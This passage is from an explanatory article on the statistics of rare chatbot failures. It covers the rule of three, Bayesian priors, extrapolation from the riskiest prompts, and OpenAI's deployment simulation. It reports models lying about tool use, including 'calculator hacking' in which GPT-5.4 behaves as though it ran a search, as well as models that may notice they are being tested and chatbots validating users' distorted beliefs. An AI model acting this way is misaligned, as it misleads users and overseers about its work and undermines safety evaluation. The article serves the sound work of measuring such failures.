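The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user adopting a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated and then ending a relationship over it. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it, in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates give 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that led to real distortion,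 because the researchers searched the moderate cases as well. They think the rates are probably lower bounds, because users may never notice a distortion or return to mention it. That holds only if the software raised few false alarms, and the researchers had at most a handful of confirmed cases to check it against.

Chance adds little uncertainty. The square root of 1,140 is about 34, which puts the severe rate between roughly 0.072% and 0.080%. The ratings are a bigger concern. On a test set of 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 matched the human rating exactly in 74% of judgments and was within one level in 96%. In a separate check, the first filter discarded nearly 12% of the conversations that the full method rated moderate or severe for distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues warn that their results are not high-precision estimates, so "tens of thousands a day, at 100 million conversations"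 is a safer summary than 76,000.

Anthropic's summary is unusual among company statements in addressing both the rate and the count. Anthropic describes severe cases as very rare and adds that, because so many people use AI, even a very low rate affects a substantial number of them.

### Why counts alarm people and percentages reassure them

Psychologists have found that people respond to the numbers in a ratio as well as to the ratio itself. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) offered people a dollar each time they drew a red jelly bean and let them choose between a bowl with more red beans and a bowl with better odds. *Innumeracy and incentives* reports that 61% preferred a bowl with 9 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10, and 40% still preferred the larger bowl when it had only 7 in 100. Participants said they knew the odds were against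 them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. This effect is called *ratio bias*, and Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd discussed it in a 2008 review under the related name *denominator neglect*, the habit of attending to the number of cases and overlooking the total.

Denes-Raj and Epstein found a similar but weaker effect in another version of the experiment, where drawing a red bean cost participants a dollar. Chatbot failures are losses too, so this version is probably the better guide to how people react to them.

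Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, asked people to rate how risky 11 well-known causes of death were. He varied the death rate and whether he expressed it per 100 or per 10,000 people. According to *How to make a risk seem riskier*, participants consistently gave higher ratings to the figures per 10,000. They rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high.

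These results suggest that either side in an argument about chatbots can mislead without saying anything false. A critic who says "560,000 people" gives the audience a large number to react to, and a company that says "0.07%" gives it a number smaller than one.

However, larger numbers do not always seem worse. *The 1-in-X Effect* found that people judged a medical condition more likely and more alarming at 1 in 200 than at 5 in 1,000, which is the same probability. Ratio bias would make 5 in 1,000 seem worse. Yamagishi's participants rated many risks and could compare them, while participants in the later study saw a single probability, as newspaper readers often do. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that wording can change how large a risk seems, but it doesn't establish that counts always alarm people more than rates.

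Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) contains both kinds of incomplete figure. It gives a percentage without a count when it quotes OpenAI's description of the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of a mental health emergency as "extremely rare." It later describes two cases without giving a denominator. One is a lawsuit by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life, and the other is a murder-suicide suspect whose conversations with the chatbot appeared to have fueled his delusions.

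The article gives a count to go with OpenAI's percentage, reporting critics' reply that 0.07% of 800 million users is still hundreds of thousands of people. The two cases are harder to convert to a rate. Dividing them by 800 million would give one in 400 million, but that would assume that the cases that reached the news were the only ones that occurred. Nor can the 560,000 from OpenAI's percentage be used as the number of cases, because that is the number of people in distress, not the number of bad answers.

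## How far a few observed failures bound the true rate

Suppose the developer in the working example holds 10,000 test conversations with its chatbot and finds no failures. The observed rate is zero, but a chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations would also show no failures in 90% of such tests, and it would fail 3,000 times a day in real use. A test with no failures rules out only rates high enough that the test would very likely have found at least one.

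### The rule of three

The *upper bound (95%)* is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the failures observed, by a method that errs at most one time in twenty. The chance that *n* independent conversations all go well, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as the failure rate *p* rises. After a clean test, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

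upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use it. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder in which no one reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials, and even at 20 it gives an upper bound of 15%, compared with the exact 14%.

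For the chatbot with 300 million conversations a day, the rule gives:

| Clean test conversations | Upper bound (95%) per conversation | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 900,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 900 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 |

Published safety tests are mostly at the small end. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, reviewed eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. No failures in 2,100 prompts gives an upper bound of one in 701. (That is a rate per test prompt, not per ordinary conversation.)

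### What it takes to support a claim of rarity

The rule also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support a claimed rate, which is three divided by that rate. Supporting "fewer than one in 10 million conversations" takes about 30 million failure-free conversations. Supporting Google's "fewer than one in every 7 million" searches would take at least 21 million checked searches, and more if any of them contained a violation.

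The working example's chatbot holds 30 million conversations in 2.4 hours, so a developer with that much traffic has enough of them, but checking them is difficult. Human reviewers spending one minute on each would need 500,000 hours. Software is faster, but it also makes mistakes.

A true claim can also fail the test. If a developer claims a failure rate below one in 10 million and the real rate is one in 30 million, there is still only a 37% chance that 30 million conversations will all be clean. If one failure turns up, the developer needs about 47 million conversations in total, with no second failure, to support the claim.

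Smaller tests barely distinguish between very low rates. If the true rate is one in 10 million, a million conversations contain no failures about 90% of the time. At ten times that rate, one in a million, they contain none 37% of the time. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely and then saw no failures should move only from 50% to 71% in favor of the lower one.

A clean test is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur compares pairs of rates, one twice the other, after a run of 520 prompts with no failures. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a person who began with even odds would now give the higher rate a 7% chance. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the higher rate would still have a 44% chance. Critics who dismiss all clean test results therefore go too far, but the rates at issue when a company calls a failure a rare edge case are usually so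 low that a few hundred prompts help little.

### What the 95% means

The 95% means that if many developers tested their chatbots and calculated bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rates. The 95% is not the probability that one particular chatbot's rate lies below its bound. That probability also depends on what people knew about the chatbot before the test.

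A developer who tests for 40 kinds of failure separately should therefore expect up to two of the 40 bounds to be too low. Selective publication makes published bounds even more likely to be too low. A chatbot that fails in 4 of every 1,000 conversations has only a 1.8% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. But a developer who repeats the test 50 times has a 60% chance of at least one failure-free run, and publishing only that run would give a bound of 3 in 1,000, which is below the true rate.

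The 95% level is a convention. At 90% the rule becomes 2.3 ÷ n, and at 99% it becomes 4.6 ÷ n. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a collection match a description by checking a sample. When the sample contains no match, the system reports a range from zero to either 2.3 ÷ n or 1%, whichever is higher, because a range of "zero to zero" would overstate the certainty. Other methods, such as the one in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), divide the 5% error between a lower and an upper limit. That gives an upper limit of 3.7 ÷ n for a test with no failures, so two honest analysts can publish somewhat different bounds from the same data.

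### When the test finds a few failures

The same reasoning works when the count is not zero. For *K* failures, the upper limit is the expected count at which finding *K* or fewer would have only a 5% chance. With one failure, the Poisson formula gives e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, and the solution is λ = 4.74. *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for particle physicists, tabulates these limits. Dividing them by the number of trials gives the upper bound on the rate. For 10,000 test conversations:

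| Failures found | Upper limit on the expected count | Failures a day at the observed rate | Failures a day at the upper bound | Bound ÷ observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 90,000 | undefined |
| 1 | 4.74 | 30,000 | 142,000 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 60,000 | 189,000 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 150,000 | 315,000 | 2.10 |

Each additional failure raises the upper bound but also brings it proportionally closer to the observed rate. The standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, so it is 50% of the expected count when that count is 4, but only 10% when it is 100. With 100 observed failures, the upper limit is about 118, only 18% above the observed count.

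The Ash audit found three failures in 20,000 conversations, an observed rate of about one in 6,700. The limit for three failures is 7.75, so the upper bound on the true rate is about one in 2,600. If the auditors had dismissed all three as edge cases and counted none, the upper bound would still have been 3 in 20,000, the same as the observed rate.

A critic may also need the lower limit. For one observed failure it is 0.051 expected failures, so a single failure in 10,000 tests makes a rate below about one in 195,000 implausible. In the working example, the test result is compatible with roughly 1,500 to 142,000 failures a day, with a 5% chance of error at each end. That range is wide, but a screenshot alone would leave a far wider one.

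### Using what is already known

Bayesian methods produce an estimate as well as a bound. They start from a *prior*, a description of how plausible each rate was before the test, and update it with the results. One common choice, the Jeffreys prior, has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the data. With *K* failures in *N* trials, the estimate is:

Jeffreys estimate = (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1)

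With this prior, the estimate is never zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) uses it for AI agents that attempted each task three times, so an agent that fails all three attempts gets an estimated success rate of 12.5% (0.5 ÷ 4). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which describes OpenAI's method for forecasting failure rates, applies the same adjustment because its calculations use logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

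With 100 failures in 10,000 trials, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.005%, and a *uniform* prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, gives 1.010%. With no failures, the choice of prior matters a lot. The last row of the next table assumes that an earlier version of the chatbot failed about once in a million conversations, and counts that record as 500,000 conversations.

| Prior, followed by 10,000 clean tests | Estimated rate | Estimated failures a day | Upper bound in failures a day |
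|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 20,000 | 15,000 | 58,000 |
| Earlier version's record | 1 in 1.02 million | 290 | 1,100 |

The three estimates differ by a factor of about 100, although the test result is the same. In the last row, almost all the information comes from the earlier version, because at a rate of one in a million we would expect all 10,000 conversations to be clean.

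Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use what they already know when they have observed no failures. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both assign a 50% probability to rates above one half, which nobody believes about a medical side effect (or a released chatbot). In their example, an older dye for X-ray images caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, which is 12 times the old dye's rate. With a prior centered on the old dye's record, the bound is 0.11% and the estimate is 0.022%.

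That estimate is about a seventh of the old rate, which seems a large change after only 167 patients. The change is so large because the prior has only as much weight as data from 28 patients. Even an analyst with a sensible prior average has to decide how much weight to give it, and a developer and a critic may disagree about that. A developer who relies on an earlier model's good record assumes that the new model resembles it, but a new version can behave noticeably worse, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did. A published Bayesian estimate should therefore include its prior, so that readers can substitute their own.

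### An upper bound is not an estimate

If a chatbot had no failures in 10,000 tests, a critic may say that the tests leave room for as many as 90,000 failures a day, but not that the chatbot probably fails that often. The bound is high mainly because the test was small. With only 1,000 clean tests, it would be 900,000 a day, though the chatbot would be no more dangerous. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a small series of operations has a higher upper limit than a large one even if the true risk is the same. Ranking two chatbots by their upper bounds is therefore misleading if one developer tested far more than the other.

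The critic's mistake has a parallel in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance favors the rule of three for assigning a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

Adding up bounds exaggerates the risk further, because it assumes the worst about every kind of failure at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine such figures. Suppose that 10,000 conversations contained none of ten kinds of failure. The bound for each kind is 90,000 a day, so the ten bounds add up to 900,000. But the bound for all ten kinds together is still 90,000, because the same 10,000 conversations contained none of them.

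The defender makes the corresponding mistake by quoting the true rate as zero when only the observed rate is zero. A developer would see no failures in most tests of a chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations.

Winkler and his co-authors describe a case in which both mistakes would have mattered. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false positives. If her parents had assumed a rate of zero, they would have concluded that she certainly had it. If they had used the rule of three's upper bound, they would have put the chance at about 2%. With a rate estimated from the screening results and experts' knowledge of the test, the chance was about 5%. Using the seemingly cautious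 upper bound would have led them to underestimate the chance of a serious illness.

A fair report of the chatbot's test would give the number of trials, the number of failures and the upper bound: no failures in 10,000 conversations, which is compatible with failure rates up to 3 in 10,000. Estimating a single likely rate, for example to decide how many staff should handle complaints, also requires a prior.

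### What the bound assumes

All these bounds depend on assumptions about the test. In the table below, "too low" means the calculated bound makes the chatbot look safer than the evidence supports.

| Assumption | Common violation | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The trials are independent | Many prompts are variations on a few templates | Too low |
| The tester detects every failure | Reviewers or software miss some | Too low |
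| The model stays the same | The developer changes the model or its settings | Too low if failures became more common, too high if they became rarer |
| The tests have the same mix of users and prompts as real use | The tests are easier or harder than real use | Too low if they are easier, too high if they are harder |

If a tester writes 400 prompts and makes 25 variations of each, the 10,000 results are not independent, because a chatbot that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per prompt and ρ (rho) measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 variations and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 10,000 prompts are worth about 2,900 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure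 rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000. Kaur notes that this is an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for published bounds.

When a test samples several responses to each prompt, the share of prompts that fail can differ from the share of responses that are bad. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that fail runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of bad responses is unknown, since the four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 of them.

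If testers know what share of failures they miss, they can raise the bound to account for them. When reviewers catch only half, a test with no observed failures bounds the true rate at 6 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of "zero events" how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Duration matters for chatbots too, because a failure that develops over 50 messages can't appear in a five-message test.

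Even a change of settings can invalidate a bound. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly gave one model the same prompt at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0, so a bound from the first test would not have covered the second.

The hardest assumption to defend is usually that the test prompts match those in real use. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known attack sets were more than three times as similar to others in the same set as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. Small differences in wording can matter too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting a query without any intent to trick the model could change the chance of a harmful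 answer by several orders of magnitude. If the tests leave out the conversations in which failures happen, no number of clean results can bound the rate in real use.

A random sample of real conversations avoids that problem for the overall rate, but it may contain few of the conversations that matter most. If 2.9% of conversations are emotional, as Anthropic estimated for Claude, a random sample of 10,000 includes about 290 of them. If the sample contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 for all conversations but about 1 in 97 for emotional ones.

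## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

To support the claim that a chatbot fails in fewer than one in 10 million conversations by counting failures, a developer needs about 30 million conversations without one. Before release, a model has had no conversations with the public, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from smaller tests. A group at Anthropic measured how likely each test prompt was to cause a failure and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model before releasing it. For the rarest failures, researchers also test risky cases more often than they occur in real use, then adjust the estimate to account for the difference.

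### The chance that one prompt causes a failure

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior in a single answer. If a test samples only one answer per prompt, a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 500 will almost certainly pass, and so will a prompt with a probability of one in a billion. If a million people sent each prompt once, the first would cause about 2,000 failures and the second probably none.

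Angell and colleagues measured how much single-answer tests miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

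The expected number of failures is the sum of the elicitation probabilities of all the prompts users send, and a few very risky prompts can dominate that sum. Suppose users send a million prompts, ten of which have an elicitation probability of one half, while the rest have one in a billion. The ten contribute five expected failures, and the other 999,990 contribute 0.001 in total. But a test of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the million has only a 1% chance of including any of the ten. To predict the number of failures at full scale, a developer therefore has to estimate how risky the riskiest prompts will be, including those not in the test.

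At least one failure can also be likely across many prompts even when no single prompt is likely to cause one. Jones and colleagues found this in some of their experiments.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The method of Jones and colleagues has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises. The score is about −2.6 for one in a million, −1.5 for one in 100 and 0.4 for one half.
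3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the prompts scored at least that high. The share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares: ln(share) = a × score + b.
5. Extend the line. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, set the share to 1 in 100,000, find the score at that point on the line and convert it back to a probability.

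The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the far end of the line is nearly straight. They don't prove that elicitation probabilities follow this pattern, so the evidence for their assumption is how accurate their forecasts were.

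Here is an invented example. In a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest prompt has one in 10,000. The line then continues as follows:

| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
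| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent by 1.5, from 10^−6 to 10^−4 and then to 10^−2.67. If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, the test would almost certainly have found no failures, yet the forecast includes a prompt that fails once in 15 attempts. That figure applies only to the riskiest prompt. Adding up the probabilities along the whole line gives an overall failure rate of roughly one per million prompts.

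### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave the prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

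For comparison, the researchers made forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts instead of fitting a line to the top ten scores. They measured most errors on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest prompt, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
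| Riskiest prompt, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability, average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, average log error (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, and 2.4 to a factor of 250. The line is clearly better, but a factor of 50 is still the difference between 300 failures a day and 15,000. Its errors also varied widely. For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% had an average log error of at least 3.5, or a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. Those from 1,000 prompts had log errors between 1.2 and 1.5, while most of those from 100 prompts had errors of about 2.

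The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. An unbiased method would be too low half the time. The line's forecasts are too low 34% of the time, so it tends to overestimate the risk, while the baseline usually underestimates it.

Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so in most of these experiments the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This calculation misses the many other sentences that could give the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average log error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17, a factor of 1.5. However, with so few answers per prompt, they could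 detect only fairly high probabilities, which leave less room for large errors.

The researchers extended the line to sets at most 1,000 times the size of their test sets. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to the working example's 300 million daily conversations would have to extend it by a factor of 300,000.

The prompts in the small and large sets also came from the same source, but real users may write differently from the testers or change their approach when a prompt fails. In the study by Angell and colleagues, rewording one harmful request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700. Even with a perfect forecast for prompts that seek dangerous information, the developer would need to know how many such prompts users send to calculate a daily count.

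### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, avoids invented prompts by starting from real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes it, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the details:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
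2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade that reply for each kind of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
4. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5 Thinking and three of its successors, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behavior, including harassment, unsafe help with self-harm, and lying about the use of tools such as web search. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not hold for those groups.

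Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for the model to notice that it is being tested, and noticing could change its behavior. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It correctly labeled at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of traditional tests.

Across three releases and 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The forecasts were therefore generally higher for more common failures. But the correlation would be the same if every forecast were ten times lower, so the median error, a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI, is better evidence of accuracy.

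For nine categories of prohibited content, the researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, a new model's rate differed from its predecessor's by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in seven. In the remaining case, the simulation predicted that prohibited sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

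But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, about what a coin toss would give. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error in eight of 11 categories, but nobody can know before release which categories those will be. Some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies, were:

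| Behavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as its predecessor. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. In the working example of 2.4 billion replies a day (300 million conversations with eight replies each), the developer would have expected 41,000 cases a day and got 845,000.

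The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT rather than to changes in what users wrote. They estimate that a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in how the two systems generated replies.

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance. According to the paper, the team registered forecasts before the release, then replaced them in April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Neither set predicted the results significantly better than the previous model's rates did.

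### How many failures could go unnoticed

The forecasts cover only kinds of failure that the developer already knows about. To look for new kinds, the OpenAI team audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Before seeing the results, they calculated how common a new kind of failure would have to be for the audit to find it almost certainly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* puts this threshold at 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000, and bases it on three choices:

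- The audit will find any new kind of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample.
- There are at most ten new kinds.
- The chance of missing any new kind at or above the threshold should be at most 5%, which allows 0.5% for each of the ten.

A failure rate of one in 35,000 would produce an average of 20 failures in 700,000 replies, and the Poisson formula gives a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. If a single case were enough to alert the auditors, the rule of three would give a much lower threshold, about one in 233,000.

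The audit found no new kind of failure. In the working example, a failure just below the threshold could still occur about 68,600 times a day:

0.0000286 × 2,400,000,000 replies = 68,640 replies a day

This is a count of replies. If each bad reply occurs in a different conversation, 68,640 conversations a day contain one, or about one in 4,400. If each conversation that goes wrong has eight bad replies, 8,580 conversations a day go wrong, or one in 35,000. Multiplying the threshold by 300 million conversations also gives 8,580, but this assumes that bad replies cluster in this way. The calculation also covers only one kind of failure, and several kinds could each stay below the threshold.

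Like the upper bound from a clean test, this figure is a limit, not an estimate. It may also be too low, because the first of the three choices is optimistic. The main evidence that the method can find new problems is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behavior was fairly common.

The pre-release simulation used fewer conversations than the audit. OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In the working example, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen 12,000 times a day.

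People outside the company can run a rougher version of the simulation. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by less than a factor of about 11 in 95% of cases. The errors were much larger for behaviors related to tools and long tasks, as expected from a sample in which about two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages. By the rule of three, the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure with a rate of 0.003%. The audit's threshold is nearly the same, even though its sample was seven times as large, because it required ten cases instead of one.

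### Oversampling risky prompts and reweighting

In the working example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen 30 times a day. OpenAI acknowledges that such a failure would probably not appear in a simulation of one million conversations. If the simulation tested every reply, the chance of seeing the failure would be about 10%. But the simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation, so if conversations average eight replies and only one goes wrong, the chance is just over 1%.

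The OpenAI paper's proposed remedy is to include more risky conversations in the sample than occur in real traffic, then correct for the difference. Suppose that a developer can identify the riskiest 0.1% of conversations and that 90% of the failures happen there. (To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the developer tests whole conversations.)

| | Risky conversations | All others |
|---|---|---|
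| Share of real traffic | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Expected failures in an ordinary sample of 1 million | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Number tested after oversampling | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected failures after oversampling | 45 | 0.005 |
| Weight of each conversation | 0.002 | 1.998 |

The weight is a group's share of real traffic divided by its share of the sample, so for risky conversations it is 0.1% ÷ 50% = 0.002. If the test finds the expected 45 failures, they count as 45 × 0.002 = 0.09 failures per million conversations, or about 27 a day, which is close to the true total of 30. A random sample of real traffic of the same size would probably have contained no failures.

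The estimate depends on knowing where the failures are. The developer would probably find no failures in the other 500,000 conversations, which would put an upper limit of 3 in 500,000 on their failure rate, or about 1,800 failures a day. So the test supports an estimate of 27 a day among risky conversations, but it can't rule out a much larger number elsewhere. To claim that the overall rate is close to one in 10 million, the developer needs another reason to believe that failures are concentrated in the risky group. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions the related problem that old conversations may not trigger dangers created by a new feature, however the developer samples them.

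Reweighting also works on answers. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the original would give an answer once in a million attempts and the unsafe version once in 100, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. An ordinary sample of 500 would contain, on average, 0.05 harmful answers. The method is a better first step for Jones and colleagues' extrapolation because it measures harmful answers in general instead of one fixed sentence. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, so most outsiders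 can't apply it to commercial chatbots.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, is the forerunner of much of this work. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output, given random inputs of a specified kind. In one approach, they searched for inputs that trigger the token and then reweighted them. In another, they recombined pieces of the model's internal activity to simulate many more inputs than they ran. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested both approaches on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, while recombination tended to overestimate their probabilities.

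Parulekar and Liu's alternative estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A chance of one in a million is the same as six successive chances of one in ten, each easy to measure. The method keeps the cases that come closest to the failure, generates variations on them, keeps the closest of those, and so on, then multiplies together the share kept at each stage. It was often more accurate than the earlier approaches when over- and underestimates counted equally, but the models in the experiments had at most four layers, far fewer than a commercial chatbot.

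Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) applied the same idea to larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internal workings. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. However, their prompts were token sequences they generated from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers more tools for studying unusual answers, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments concern the readability of text from a model trained on the TinyStories dataset, not safety failures.

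## Correcting for missed failures and false alarms

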